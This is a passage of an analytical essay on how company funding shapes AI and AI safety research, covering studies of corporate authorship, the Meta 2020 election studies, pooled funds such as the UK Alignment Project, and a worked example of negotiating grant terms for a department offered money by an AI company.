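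Professors who wrote about AI ethics were as likely to have company funding as AI professors in general. This suggests that companies were funding AI research broadly rather than seeking out ethicists, although only 33 ethics professors disclosed enough about their funding to be classified. The finding is now mostly of historical interest because it predates Anthropic and most of today's safety funding.

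Bosten and Kleinberg found that 27.65% of 58,687 papers on language processing from 2000 to 2024 had at least one author employed by a company. The share stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Company staff wrote 2.68% of the papers on their own, so about nine in ten papers with a company author also had an author from elsewhere. The study counted employers, not grants, so a university author with a Google grant but no job there isn't counted as a company author.

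Counts of papers with company authors depend heavily on the method. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, checked 100 papers by hand from the 2022 meeting of EMNLP, a leading language-processing conference, and found company authors on 44. They compared this with an earlier automated count, which had found company authors on 13.3% of that year's papers in the field's main archive. Bosten and Kleinberg used the same archive and got 36% for the same year. The two archive counts probably differed in which companies they included and which papers they covered.

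Aitken and colleagues also found that 87 of the 100 papers used a pre-trained language model, and companies had built nearly all of these models. A research group can therefore depend on companies without receiving money or credits from them. Papers with company authors were harder to check because only 75% came with public code, compared with 94% of purely academic papers.

### Which risks companies and universities study

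Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked specifically at safety research. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, including Berkeley, Stanford and MIT. Using an OpenAI model that read titles and abstracts, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability (795 from universities and 383 from companies) and sorted them into eight subjects. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided credit according to each institution's share of the authors.

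Company researchers focused on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. University researchers did most of the work on ethics and bias, such as errors that affect one race or income group more than another. The team also searched all the generative AI papers for words related to particular risks and settings.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
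|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives explain much of this, because research on harms to real users could put off customers and help people who sue. That explanation fits the rows on misinformation and medicine better than the last row. False answers and faulty code are embarrassing too, yet company researchers studied them at about twice the university rate. Companies have a reason to fix such errors because customers complain about them. Companies and universities studied persuasion at nearly the same rate.

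Only 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers covered any of the risks or settings on the team's list, so university researchers hardly made up for what the companies neglected. The small gap between them also depends on the words the team chose. A paper about lonely people and chatbots could easily have gone uncounted if it never used the word "addictive" or "persuasive."

The table groups researchers by employer, not by funder. A Berkeley professor who pays students from a Google grant counts as a university author, and someone employed by both a university and a company counts under only one of them. If company money had already drawn university researchers towards the subjects companies prefer, the two groups would look more alike, and the table would understate the companies' influence.

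Strauss and colleagues also attribute the focus on alignment to a philosophy that stresses unlikely but catastrophic risks. They say this philosophy spread through the companies and later through university centres such as Berkeley's. But the Berkeley centre got most of its money from a foundation, so a university group can share a company's interests without taking the company's money.

### Whose papers people cite

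The companies in that study published fewer papers than the universities, but their generative AI papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. A few papers can account for much of an organization's total. The data excluded the citations of one OpenAI paper, which had about 13,000, while all of OpenAI's other papers together had under 18,000.

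In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues compared funders using the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022.

| Funding acknowledged in the paper | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or nonprofit funders only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
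| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The typical company-funded paper was cited almost twice as often as the typical paper with other funding. Companies may pick professors who are already widely cited, and some company-backed papers introduce software or data that later researchers cite whenever they use it. Funding also explains less than 2% of the variation in citations between papers. Gnewuch and Ruas give a figure of 13.3%, but that is the correlation (0.133), which has to be squared to give the share of variation.

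According to the paper's abstract, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. These percentages match each group's h-index (the largest number h such that h of its papers have at least h citations) divided by its number of papers. That ratio tends to fall as the number of papers grows, so the medians are a better guide.

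The title also refers to "greater insularity", meaning that company-funded researchers mostly cite each other. They cited company-funded work about two percentage points more than average, but researchers with public funding and those with no funding favoured work from their own groups even more.

The share of AI papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, which goes against the idea that companies are steadily taking over AI research. Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that companies had started to publish more on their own websites and as preprints. This would explain a drop in papers by company staff better than a drop in papers by professors with company grants, who still need conference papers for their careers. The data stop in 2022, so it isn't clear whether the decline continued. They also exclude NeurIPS, where a lot of safety research appears,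 because the database didn't cover it.

Any bias in company-funded papers would matter more in the most-cited ones, because they reach more students, journalists and officials. Citation counts don't show whether the papers are biased.

### Facebook, Instagram and the 2020 election

In 2020 Meta's researchers and 17 outside academics began a set of studies on how Facebook and Instagram affected American voters. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics. The founders of Social Science One had recommended both to Meta, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from Meta and agreed with the company at the start that they would publish whatever they found.

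The research partnership with Meta on the 2020 US election had an observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, who sat in on 350 online meetings and had access to emails and drafts. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner said he thought the studies were rigorous, ethical and trustworthy, but he didn't want future projects to copy the arrangement because the academics had "independence by permission" from Meta.

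#### Who approved the designs

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, say that Meta had to approve every experimental design. Wagner described a narrower power, saying that Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds but the academics controlled the design, the interpretation and the wording of the papers. Meta also stopped them from inventing new features to test, a limit that privacy doesn't obviously justify. They could change the order of people's feeds or ask people to leave Facebook, but they couldn't build and test a version of Facebook that might divide people less.

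The academics never held the raw data on individual users. They checked the code and could watch over a shared screen as Meta's researchers ran it. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything. Meta refused one team's request for data on who follows whom. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

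Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the experiments first. They told Wagner they expected the papers on the experiments to be the least likely to show large effects. The academics had good reasons to agree, because the experiments were also the quickest to analyse and the easiest to publish in a leading journal. But the first headlines were then about how little effect Facebook seemed to have.

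#### What the experiments found

The first four papers came out in July 2023. One of them, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, describes an experiment in which 23,377 users saw about a third fewer posts from people and pages that shared their politics. This had no measurable effect on eight political attitudes. A later paper, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, found that removing political adverts from people's feeds for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarisation, knowledge or turnout.

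These results were very favourable to Meta, but the academics don't seem to have been looking for them. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists their hypotheses, one of which was that showing posts in chronological order, instead of letting Facebook's algorithm rank them, would reduce polarisation.

The experiments' design may still have favoured small effects. Wagner said that an election is probably when researchers are least likely to see polarisation fall. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that a break of a few weeks may not undo effects built up over years, and that people who leave Facebook still live among people who use it. The experiments are good evidence about short changes during a heated campaign, but much weaker evidence about how Facebook affected American politics over a decade.

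#### The 63 temporary measures

In an experiment from 24 September to 23 December 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the normal algorithm. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower with the algorithm, so the algorithm appeared to protect against misinformation.

But the algorithm Guess and colleagues studied wasn't in its normal state, because Meta had introduced 63 "break-glass" measures, temporary changes meant to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. The published paper didn't report them. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a different Meta dataset and found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% while the measures were probably in force. They concluded that the measures could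 explain a considerable part of the difference Guess and colleagues had reported.

A rough calculation suggests how much the measures affected the result. Suppose they cut untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24% from election day, 3 November, and didn't change the chronological feed. They would then have covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days and lowered the algorithmic feed's average by about 13%. Without them, the algorithmic feed would have had about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. The 32% is only an illustration, because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the exact timing of most of the measures isn't public.

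Meta had an obvious reason for the measures unrelated to the study, and there is no good evidence that anyone was trying to rig the comparison. Guess and colleagues had also warned that a different algorithm might give different results. But a company that can change its product during an experiment can change the result, deliberately or not, and registering the study in advance does not prevent this. AI safety researchers face the same problem when they test a model through a company's website, because the company can add a filter overnight.

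#### A result just short of significance

Allcott, Gentzkow, Mason and their colleagues (2024) reported in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* that deactivating Facebook accounts before the vote lowered a measure of self-reported votes for Trump by 0.026 units. According to Nieman Lab (2024), the p-value was 0.015 and the q-value was 0.076.

A p-value of 0.015 means that if leaving Facebook had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 1.5% of the time. This passes the usual 5% test. But the more outcomes researchers test, the more likely they are to get a false alarm. With 20 independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one at the 5% level is 64%. Researchers can correct for this by using q-values to limit the expected share of false alarms among the results a study calls significant. The team had committed in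 advance to a limit of 0.05, so this result, with a q-value of 0.076, didn't qualify.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that Meta has used looser standards when looking for benefits. Meta's researchers accepted p-values below 0.1 in a study of Facebook and well-being, and below the usual 0.05 in studies suggesting that Facebook increased voter turnout. The Trump result would have counted as an effect by either standard.

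Meta's studies didn't all use the word "significant" to mean the same thing, so a reader comparing them should look at the size of each effect and its range of uncertainty. The inconsistency isn't a good reason to criticise the deactivation study. Correcting for many tests is sound practice, and the team chose its threshold before it had the results and openly reported that the effect narrowly missed it. Matthew Gentzkow, one of the lead researchers, told a seminar that the effect was "not tiny".

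#### The defence

Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, made the company's case in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*. He said that the academics were unpaid and didn't answer to Meta, that Meta couldn't restrict their findings, and that the registered plans would let people check that nobody had hidden a result. Meta also planned to archive de-identified data at the University of Michigan so that others could rerun the analysis.

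Wagner's account supports much of this. The academics hired their own press team and refused to meet with Meta's. Executives outside the research team were not supposed to see the first four papers until a few weeks before publication. He also agreed that the academics could not have written these papers without Meta, which is probably the best argument for the project.

Registration was a weaker safeguard than Clegg suggested. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that one of the papers disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan. Many may have been sensible, but each let the researchers make a choice that the plan was supposed to settle in advance.

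The academics received no grants from Meta. Measured by the share of their funding that Meta could withdraw, they were fully independent of the company, but Meta still had influence because it controlled the data, the platform and the list of permitted experiments.

A newer Meta project, with the nonprofit Center for Open Science, has the same weakness. Four outside labs will study teenagers' well-being, and the project's format guarantees publication whatever they find. But according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the labs can't study what content the teenagers saw. Meta's own research found that content close to promoting eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, and 3.3% of what other teenagers saw. The labs can't test whether that content does harm.

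### Researchers who published unwelcome findings

Academics who work with a company can still dispute its claims. When Clegg said that the election studies added to evidence that Facebook's key features don't cause harmful polarisation on their own, several of the project's researchers objected strongly, as did Wagner and officials at *Science*, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Meta reportedly asked *Science* to add a question mark to the headline on its coverage, "Wired to Split", and the journal replied that it considered its presentation fair.

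A later paper from the project was less favorable to Meta than the first four. It found that misinformation on Facebook spread mostly through long chains of individual users sharing posts, while Facebook's ordinary moderation mainly targeted pages and groups. It also suggested that the emergency measures were partly responsible for changes in how often misinformation spread widely, which supports Bagchi and colleagues' concern. Bagchi and colleagues themselves relied on data Meta supplied under an agreement, though Meta neither paid for their work nor reviewed it.

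These examples show that company support does not always silence people. However, they come from social media research, and the project's academics had taken no money from Meta, so the examples may provide little evidence about a doctoral student in AI safety whose stipend comes from the company that made the model being studied.

A few papers with findings unfavourable to AI companies can't show whether company funding changes how often such findings appear. If funding reduced the share of AI safety papers with unfavourable findings from 55% to 40%, there would still be 40 such papers in every hundred, and a defender of the funding could cite all of them.

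None of the studies of AI papers discussed above tested this. Gnewuch and Ruas compared citations, and Strauss and colleagues compared subjects. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest that future researchers could use their data to examine whether papers with company authors present findings differently.

### How to test for a funding effect in AI safety

A good test would compare evaluations by groups with and without ties to the company that made the model. A tie could mean money, credits or a job from that company in the past three years. Each pair would cover the same version of the model and the same danger, such as help with cyberattacks. Both groups would need the same access, because otherwise a difference in findings could come from one group having seen more of the model.

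Someone would then have to remove the names, employers and acknowledgements from each paper. Two people who don't know the funder should classify each paper's conclusions independently, to see how often they agree. They would need a fixed definition of "favourable", such as that the paper describes the model as safe enough for the use it tested. They should record results and conclusions separately, since the drug studies found that sponsored authors' conclusions matched their own data less often.

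Suppose that 60% of the tied groups' papers and 45% of the others reach favourable conclusions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size with the usual 5% test, the study needs about this many papers in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. The ratio of 60% to 45% is 1.33, almost exactly what Cochrane found for the conclusions of drug and device studies, so it is a reasonable effect size to plan for. Detecting a smaller effect would require a far larger study.

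| Favourable conclusions, tied groups | Favourable conclusions, other groups | Papers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 45% | about 93 |
| 60% | 45% | about 170 |
| 55% | 45% | about 390 |
| 50% | 45% | about 1,560 |

Finding 170 papers by groups with company ties could be difficult. Strauss and colleagues had 795 safety papers from six universities over five years. If companies funded a tenth of them, roughly the share that Gnewuch and Ruas found for AI papers in general, only about 80 would qualify, and many of those wouldn't evaluate a particular model. The study would have to cover more universities and the much larger number of papers published since March 2025.

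Papers from the same group tend to reach similar conclusions, so 170 papers from 20 groups contain less information than 170 from 170 groups. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between papers from the same group, the study would need about 300 papers on each side. Careful matching could reduce that number, because it removes differences between models.

Past papers don't show the tests that went unpublished. It would be better to recruit research groups before they begin, have them register every test, and count any missing results. This would take longer, but it would also let the organisers give every group the same version of the model.

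Even a clear gap between the findings of funded and unfunded researchers wouldn't show that money had changed anyone's conclusions, because the companies might have chosen groups that were already lenient, an effect called industrial selection. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company, and the same could be done with grants. A lottery would be the most convincing approach. If a company had 80 good applicants and money for 40, it could choose the recipients at random, and an outside team could compare what the two groups found about the company's models over the next three years.

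## Deciding whether to accept, change or refuse company money

A department that has been offered company money has to decide before a matched study or a funding lottery can show whether such money shifts findings in AI safety. It has to rely on evidence from medical and social media research, and on what it knows about its own work. It can also ask for the money in a different form, which is often better than accepting the offer as it stands or refusing it.

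### The argument for refusing

The argument has four premises:

1. The company has a stake in what the group finds.
2. Company funding tends to shift findings in the company's favour.
3. Safeguards do not remove the shift.
4. The group could get money elsewhere.

Abdalla and Abdalla, who would cut or severely limit company ties, come closest to holding all four. METR acts on a similar view by taking no money from AI companies. Some universities set a precedent in the early 2000s when they stopped accepting tobacco industry money, according to O'Connor and Callender's *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*.

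#### The company's stake

A company has an obvious stake in the results when a research group tests its models. Its stake in theoretical work is much smaller, because a theorem about computational complexity is unlikely to drive away OpenAI's customers. The best response to the concern about model testing is that companies also benefit from learning about flaws. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the labs have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful research, and the field needs independent teams to test different assumptions. That is plausible, but a company that wants to learn about a flaw may still not want its customers to hear about it.

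#### The shift in findings

In drug research, company-funded studies probably favor the funder slightly more than other studies do on average, and the difference is probably larger when the funder takes part in the trial. Defenders of company money can reply that nobody has measured this difference in AI safety, and that it may arise because companies choose to fund researchers whose methods already tend to produce favorable results, which is called industrial selection.

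The selection reply has an odd consequence. If money changes researchers' judgment, a strict group protects its findings by refusing. But if companies merely help lenient researchers grow, a strict group that refuses may leave the money to somebody more lenient, and the field's results become more reassuring. A strict group could then do more good by accepting, provided it stayed strict. (Most groups probably believe they would.)

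#### The limits of safeguards

Bak-Coleman and colleagues think that few if any safeguards currently protect technology research. They point to a gap in registered reports, for which a journal reviews a study's plan and promises to publish whatever the result. A company can analyse its own data privately and invite academics to register the study only once it knows how the result will come out. Other choices never appear in a plan. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* says that philosophers with industry ties may give weak objections "plenty of air" and dismiss strong ones in a few sentences, and that readers can't see this choice in the text.

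An incomplete safeguard can still be worth having. The sponsorship effect in drug trials shrank after journals began to require registration, although other rules changed too. Safeguards probably don't remove all of a funder's influence, but that is a reason to refuse the money only if the remaining influence does more harm than losing the research would.

#### Other sources of money

Philosophers can sometimes find funding from outside AI companies. *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* (Weinberg, 2026) reported that the London School of Economics had received $5.3m from Good Ventures for a group that will study the largest problems raised by transformative AI. But philosophers need little computing power, and no foundation can give a group access to a company's unreleased model.

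Public money is scarcer than company money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues put Meta's research and development spending at $43.8bn in 2024, while US federal grants for research on misinformation came to $267m over the four years of the Biden administration. Meta presumably spent most of its money on building products, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but the gap would still be large. In a New York Times article about AI labs' growing role in shaping academic research, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and James Evans warned that a world with industry funding and no National Science Foundation money for social science "will skew public debate" (described in Farrell 2026, *How should social science think about AI?*; quoted in Matias 2026). That is a good reason to campaign for public funding, but campaigning doesn't help a group that needs money this year.

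Private donors may also share the companies' preferences. According to *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the EA Forum, groups whose work implies that Anthropic should slow down are unlikely to get much money from Anthropic's newly rich staff, even if nobody at the company asks for this. The argument holds only if many donors have similar preferences, and it is too early to know whether they will.

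A company has the largest stake in tests of its newest models, and those tests are also the hardest research to do without its help. Refusing company money makes the most sense for policy research. A company may have just as much to lose from a study that supports stricter regulation, but the researchers need little besides salaries.

### The argument for accepting

The argument for accepting also has four premises:

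1. The research is valuable and would not happen without the company.
2. Outsiders add something that the company's staff can't.
3. Good terms can keep the company's influence small.
4. Readers will know about the tie and can allow for it.

#### Research that needs the company

Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science "is not structured to support that".

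Most safety research, however, doesn't involve training a leading model. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that a company with its own data and research teams may be able to do the study alone, or may already have done it. The academics would then be adding their good name to a result the company had picked. A research group should ask what the company expects to learn from the study that its own staff couldn't find out.

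The law may also give researchers another way to get access to AI companies. From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo yearly independent audits of catastrophic risks, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). California passed a law in September 2026 that sets up a system for approving evaluators, but it doesn't require any company to use an approved evaluator.

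#### What outsiders add

OpenAI wants outside teams to explore ideas that don't fit any one company's plans. Universities are well suited to this, and their results are easier for the public to believe. But Kalkar and colleagues argue that the company controls the terms of an outside evaluation whether it pays for the work or just agrees to it. They cite reports of companies withholding details about their models and giving evaluators very little time. A professor who gets four days with a model may contribute little beyond the university's reputation, so the value of university involvement depends on the access the company provides.

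#### Good terms

Craig Callender, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, says he and Cailin O'Connor advocate "transparency, not disassociation", though he would support disassociation in special cases such as tobacco. He also sees room for policies in between. For example, the University of California can accept tobacco money, but an offer triggers a special review. Universities could review offers from AI companies in the same way, with outside members on the review board.

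#### Readers who know about the tie

In an open letter, O'Connor and Callender asked philosophy journals to make authors disclose relevant industry ties. The letter had around 170 signatures when they wrote about it. Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, replied that he did not object to disclosure but that a norm against reviewing industry-connected papers "would be something else entirely". Patrick Lin, who signed the letter and also has industry ties, worried that long disclosure forms could discourage people from submitting papers.

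The strongest objection to relying on disclosure is that it often fails. Many social media researchers left their industry ties out of their papers, and people in experiments have often adjusted poorly for ties they knew about. Universities can reasonably require disclosure when they accept company money, but the fact that the funding will be disclosed is a poor reason to accept it.

### O'Connor and Anthropic's offer to social scientists

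O'Connor, a philosopher of science at the University of California, Irvine, is wary of company money but doesn't reject it outright. In *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money*, O'Connor (2026) asked what the "funding-starved social sciences" would lose by taking Anthropic's $200m. In a paper she co-wrote, Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they are not advocating "an absolute firewall" between industry and universities. They value collaboration because it can give academics data they couldn't otherwise get and turn research into better products and policies.

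The size of Anthropic's grants is one reason for caution. If an economics group with $2m a year wins a $5m project lasting three years, Anthropic will supply about 45% of its budget. But Anthropic wants partners who will publicly share what they learn at key milestones, which makes it harder to bury an unwelcome result. A group could ask Anthropic to write a right to publish into the contract and to let outsiders choose who receives the grants.

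### FAccT's refusal of one sponsor

In March 2021 the organisers of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, suspended Google's sponsorship of that year's meeting, but they did not refuse all sponsorship. Google had just dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led its ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru. Gebru had left three months earlier in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that Google fired her for refusing to retract the paper, while Google said that she had resigned. FAccT published the paper in the same month that it suspended Google's sponsorship.

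The organisers told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that having Google as a sponsor that year would not be in the community's best interests, and that they would revise their sponsorship policy. Google's researchers still presented papers. The decision denied Google the good publicity of sponsoring the event but did not affect the grants and jobs that attendees had from companies. It was also much easier than refusing a research grant would have been, since no student's stipend depended on the sponsorship.

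FAccT objected to Google's conduct, not to its stake in the research, which had been just as large when Google sponsored earlier meetings. Refusing money because of a company's conduct gives companies a reason to treat critics well, but it also requires the recipient to judge every donor. Tofel (2026) argues in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* that a newsroom with a list of banned donors invites doubts about whether it can cover those donors fairly, and seems to endorse the ones it accepts. An AI safety group that took Anthropic's money but refused OpenAI's would have the same problem when it compared their models. Refusing money from every company whose models it tests would be more consistent, though more expensive.

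### Changing the form of the money

A group that wants the research but not the influence can ask for a different arrangement.

| Arrangement | Influence it removes | Influence it leaves | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed endowment | The threat to stop a professor's pay | The choice of field, and the hope of another gift | Yes, widely, but apparently without a test of its effect on findings |
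| Pooled fund run by a third party | The company's choice of recipient, if it has no vote | The choice of subjects, and the fund's need for contributors | Yes, in air pollution and AI alignment research |
| Limit on one company's share | One company's power to close the group | Interests that several companies share | Apparently only proposed |
| Public register of agreements | Secret terms | Informal pressure, and bad terms that nobody challenges | For payments to American doctors, but not for full research contracts |
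| Levy on company grants | Some of the company's control over which subjects grow | Influence over the funded work | Only proposed, though Italy taxes drug promotion |
| Ignoring company income in promotions | The employer's pressure to bring in company money | The advantage of the extra papers it pays for | Apparently only proposed |

Pooled funds have the best track record. The Health Effects Institute in Boston has studied air pollution since 1980, with core funding split roughly equally between the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers. In 2000 it published a reanalysis of two studies that had linked fine-particle pollution to early deaths. Industry groups had attacked the studies, but the reanalysis upheld the link. This shows that a pooled fund can publish findings that hurt its contributors, though one unwelcome result doesn't prove that the fund is unbiased.

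A limit on each company's share of a research group's budget can still leave the group dependent on the industry. If each company may provide 20%, four companies can provide 80%, and all four might dislike a study that supports stricter licensing. The group would also need a limit on the industry's total share.

At a rate of 20%, Kirkham's proposed levy on a $1.5m company grant would raise $300,000 for research that companies won't fund. Italy instead requires drug companies to pay 5% of what they spend promoting drugs to doctors into a fund that supports independent research, among other things. Because this levy doesn't depend on company grants, it doesn't give universities a reason to want more of them.

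Kirkham's other idea, ignoring company grants in promotion decisions, would help a lecturer who turned one down. But a rival whose company grant pays for three students will still publish more papers, so the promotion committee would also have to judge each person on a few of their best papers and ignore the total number.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched a pooled fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025. The fund started with £15m, and its first backers included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. OpenAI then gave $7.5m (about £5.6m). By February 2026 the total had passed £27m, for some 60 projects, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI's contribution was about a fifth of that total, enough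 for around twelve average-sized grants.

*The Alignment Project*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists 16 backers. Besides the four companies, they include Canadian and Australian government bodies, two British research funders, Schmidt Sciences and several smaller philanthropic and investment funds. Grants in the first round ranged from £50,000 to £1m, and some researchers could also get computing power.

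#### Who chose the projects

The UK AI Security Institute screened short proposals for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their plans with an assigned adviser, called a research sponsor. A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the full applications. But according to the institute's *How to apply*, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", and funders other than the institute could set their own grant terms.

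So the rules let contributors see proposals and influence the choice. OpenAI says that it did not influence the process and that its money paid for additional projects that had already passed review. The dates support this, because the institute had planned to make its decisions in November 2025, three months before the government announced OpenAI's contribution. But the claim covers only OpenAI's role in that round. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were funders from the start, and there seems to be no public record of whether they scored any proposals.

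Some of the fund's advisers also have company ties. The UK AI Security Institute names seven experts who guide the project's direction and research focus. One is Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, and another is listed as a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. The fund mostly supports work on ways to make AI systems safer, so a researcher who wanted to ask whether a company should have released a model at all would probably need to apply elsewhere.

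The fund is still a clear improvement on direct grants from OpenAI, because a British government body makes the payments and OpenAI would have to persuade it to stop paying a researcher who embarrassed the company. But the institute pays most grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on their progress, so small teams have little protection if a payment is late. The institute also values its priority access to the companies' best models, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

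Pooled funds can also disappear. According to *Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute at first expected to reopen applications in summer 2026. It later said that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it plans other academic grants. The trade publication DIGIT called £27m "a rounding error" next to what companies spend on developing AI. A fund of that size can't replace direct company support for every group that needs it.

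### A worked decision

In this hypothetical case, an AI company offers a department $1.5m a year for five years for a professor who will test the company's models. Each year, the money would cover the professor ($300,000), two postdoctoral researchers ($250,000), four doctoral students ($320,000), an engineer ($200,000) and computing ($430,000). The department's safety group already has $3m a year from public funders and foundations.

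#### Would the tests happen anyway?

In the earlier example of 100 safe and 100 unsafe models, the independent test classified 160 of the 200 correctly, or 80%. The company-tied test classified 145 correctly, or 72.5%, and guessing would get about 50%. Let *p* be the chance that an independent group will run the tests if the department refuses. Refusing and accepting give equally good results on average when:

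0.50 + 0.30*p* = 0.725, so *p* = 0.75

The department should therefore refuse only if it is more than 75% sure that an independent group will do the work. It is unlikely to be that sure if the work involves tests that need the company's cooperation.

This treats all mistakes as equally bad. If passing an unsafe model is twice as bad as failing a safe one, the tied test's mistakes add up to 5 + (2 × 50) = 105 points. Holding back all 200 models untested would give only 100 points, so the tied test would be worse than no test. But a company is unlikely to hold back a model because a university hasn't tested it. The 75% figure is therefore the better guide, and the department should at least negotiate.

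#### Terms to ask for

The company could pay the whole $7.5m at once as an endowment. At a 4% yearly draw, that would provide $300,000 a year, which would pay the professor permanently but leave nothing for students, staff or computing. Endowment would make sense if the department could find the other $1.2m a year elsewhere. If it can't, it should ask for these terms:

- The company pays $3m at signing and $1.5m at the start of each of the next three years, in cash. If it stopped after the first year, the department would have $1.5m left, and the four students would need $960,000 of that to finish four-year doctorates.
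- The university appoints the professor after an open search, with tenure, and promises to take over the salary if the company's money ends.
- The professor chooses the tests, registers each one in advance, and spends at least a third of the testing budget on other companies' models.
- An outsider sets the threshold for calling a model unsafe before testing starts.
- The company may comment on a draft for 30 days, or request up to 90 days to fix a specific dangerous flaw. After that the professor may publish.
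- The company provides the same model version that it plans to sell, lets an outsider check this, and keeps access open for a year after the grant ends.
- The company adds $300,000 a year for safety research that it has no part in choosing.
- The university publishes the agreement.

#### When to refuse

The department can give up the extra $300,000, or accept a smaller share of tests on rival models, and still have a worthwhile agreement. It should refuse the money if the company insists on a veto over publication, the right to choose or remove the professor, or the right to stop paying at any time with no money in reserve. It should also refuse if the terms about publication and payment have to stay secret, because nobody outside could then check whether the company has any of those powers.

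The amount matters too. The company would supply $1.5m of the group's new total of $4.5m, or 33%. If the department had a 25% limit, it could accept $1m a year and turn down the rest. There is no evidence that 25% is the right limit, but setting one before the offer arrives makes it harder to justify accepting a larger share.

Registration has the best supporting evidence of the terms listed, and that evidence comes from medicine. Experiments on disclosure have had mixed results. The other terms are based on experience with bad contracts and on common sense, and nobody appears to have tested whether they change what AI safety researchers find.

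#### What to monitor each year

Someone outside the department should check these figures every year and publish them.

| What to check | When to act |
|---|---|
| The company's share of the group's budget and of junior salaries | Either share passes the department's limit |
| Registered tests without a published result | A result is more than a year late and the professor hasn't publicly explained why |
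| Days between a finished draft and publication | The company has used the longer delay for more than one paper in a year |
| Thresholds for the company's models and for its rivals' | They differ without a reason given in advance |
| A sample of tests that another group has repeated | The other group finds clearly more failures in the company's models |
| Projects that the professor dropped | Several would have embarrassed the company |

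If the professor runs 20 tests a year, another group might repeat five of them. If it finds four failures where the professor found two, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the difference continues for three years, the department should ask the professor to explain it and have the other group repeat every test.

With advance payment, the company will have paid everything it promised by the start of the fourth year, but the professor may still feel pressure to please it in the hope of another five years of funding. The department could agree at the outset not to take more money from the company until two years after the grant ends. It would then have to find new funding for the postdocs and the engineer, and should start looking in the third year.
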